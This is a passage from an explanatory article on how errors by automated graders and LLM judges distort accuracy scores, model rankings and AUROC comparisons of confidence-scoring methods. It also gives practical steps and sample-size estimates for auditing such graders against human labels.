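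Their remedy is to calculate the AUROC separately with several judges and prompts, then average the results. Four judges roughly halved the random variation compared with one. Averaging cannot remove a bias that all the judges share, so human labels are still necessary.

### Why the best methods lose most

Ilia and Aziz calculated each method's AUROC with human labels and again with automated graders, which they sorted by F1. They covered twelve settings, made up of four answering models and three groups of questions. Averaging their published results over the settings gives the following changes:

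| Grader's F1 | Best method | Middle method | Worst method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.7 | −0.04 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.02 | +0.04 |
| Below 0.3 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.12 |

The best methods lost the most AUROC, but part of this would happen with any noisy grader. Random errors pull every AUROC towards 0.5, so the highest ones drop the most. Any change in rank also has to move the truly best method down and the truly worst one up.

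Random errors can't explain the last row, though. The worst methods had an average true AUROC of 0.58, and the bad graders moved it further from 0.5, to 0.70. The best methods' average fell from 0.78 to 0.65, below that of the worst. In one setting, TriviaQA answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, the method ranked last using human labels rose from 0.67 to 0.96 and nearly ranked first.

The explanation lies in the confidence of the misgraded answers. A method gains or loses credit unfairly according to where they fall:

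| Grading error | If the method's confidence was high | If the method's confidence was low |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer rejected | unfair penalty | unfair reward |
| Wrong answer accepted | unfair reward | unfair penalty |

An informative method gives high confidence to most correct answers and low confidence to most wrong ones, so most of the grader's errors fall in the two penalty cells. An uninformative method spreads its confidence more evenly across correct and wrong answers, so the penalties and rewards from the grader's errors roughly cancel.

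F1 doesn't show whether a grader favours some confidence methods over others. On TriviaQA answers from Llama 3.1 8B, the three best graders were ROUGE-L with a cutoff of 0.1, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-5.4-mini, all with similar F1. ROUGE-L seemed to penalise the model's stated confidence more than the two judges did, while GPT-5.4-mini may have penalised the probability of the answer more. Even among graders with an F1 of 0.8 to 0.9, agreement with the human ranking of the seven methods varied considerably.

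Each setting had only 100 labelled answers, so the rankings based on human labels are uncertain too. If 85 of the answers were correct, a measured AUROC of 0.75 would have a margin of error of about 0.12. Comparisons between graders are more reliable than that margin implies, because all the graders judged the same answers, but a single setting's ranking of seven methods deserves little weight.

Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) found in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* that confidence methods predict errors better on unambiguous questions than on ambiguous ones. One of their examples from AmbigQA asks what it is called when you mix up the letters of a word, and both "dyslexia" and "anagram" are acceptable answers. A model may appear uncertain because it could give either answer, even though both are correct.

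That explanation is plausible, but a small LLM judge, Gemma 2 2B, decided which answers were correct, and small judges may make more mistakes on ambiguous questions. Those mistakes would lower the measured AUROC even if the confidence scores were equally good. Human labels for a few hundred answers to each kind of question would show how much of the difference comes from the grader.

### Matching the audit to the use

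The right test for a grader depends on what someone plans to do with its verdicts:

| Use | What matters most | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a strong model's accuracy | TPR | TPR on that model's own answers |
| Reporting a weak model's accuracy | FPR | FPR on that model's own answers |
| Ranking models | Equal rates across models | Grader's score minus human score, for each model |
| Keeping only correct answers | Low FPR | Precision at the expected base rate |
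| Flagging wrong answers for review | High TPR and low FPR | Share of rejected answers that are truly wrong |
| Testing confidence scores | Errors unrelated to confidence | AUROC with human labels and with the grader |

When mistakes are rarer, a larger share of a grader's flags are false alarms. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) estimates that 25% of its best judge's warnings would be real if 1% of actions were faulty, compared with 63% if 5% were faulty. A grader that is useful for reviewing a weak model's answers could therefore waste reviewers' time on a strong model's.

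For a ranking, an auditor can proceed as follows:

1. Decide how small a gap between models the benchmark needs to detect.
2. Draw a random sample of questions and label every model's answers to them. If that is too expensive, start with the closest competitors and the model whose answers are longest or most unusual.
3. Subtract the human score from the grader's score for each model. If the result is about the same for all of them, the errors cancel in the ranking.
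4. Where the results differ, compare the TPR and FPR by model to find out which kind of error is responsible, then change the prompt, correct the scores or label more answers.

The third step needs many labels. If the grader misjudges 6% of each model's answers and its errors on the two models are independent, an audit of 300 questions can estimate the difference in bias to within about 4 points. Estimating it to within 2 points takes about 1,150 questions. Most audits are therefore too small to confirm a leaderboard gap of 1 point, unless the grader makes very few errors.

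A very accurate grader needs less checking, because its errors can only move the scores so far. The better model is sure to stay ahead, apart from sampling error, if

true gap > (better model's accuracy × FNR on its answers) + (weaker model's error rate × FPR on its answers)

Suppose two models have true accuracies of 80% and 75%. If the grader rejects at most 3% of each model's correct answers and accepts at most 3% of its wrong ones, grading errors can narrow the 5-point gap by at most 3.15 points, so the better model still ranks first. If both limits are 10%, the errors can narrow the gap by up to 10.5 points, and the order depends on whether the grader's error rates are similar for the two models.

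For confidence scores, the auditor calculates each method's AUROC on the labelled answers, first with human labels and then with the grader's verdicts. If the methods' order changes by more than chance would explain, plotting the confidence each method gave to the grader's false positives and false negatives will show which methods the grader favours. The auditor can also test answer length as if it were a confidence score, which takes little extra work. If length has a much higher AUROC with the grader's verdicts than with human labels, the grader probably favours short or long answers, and any method that depends on length will get the same unfair advantage.
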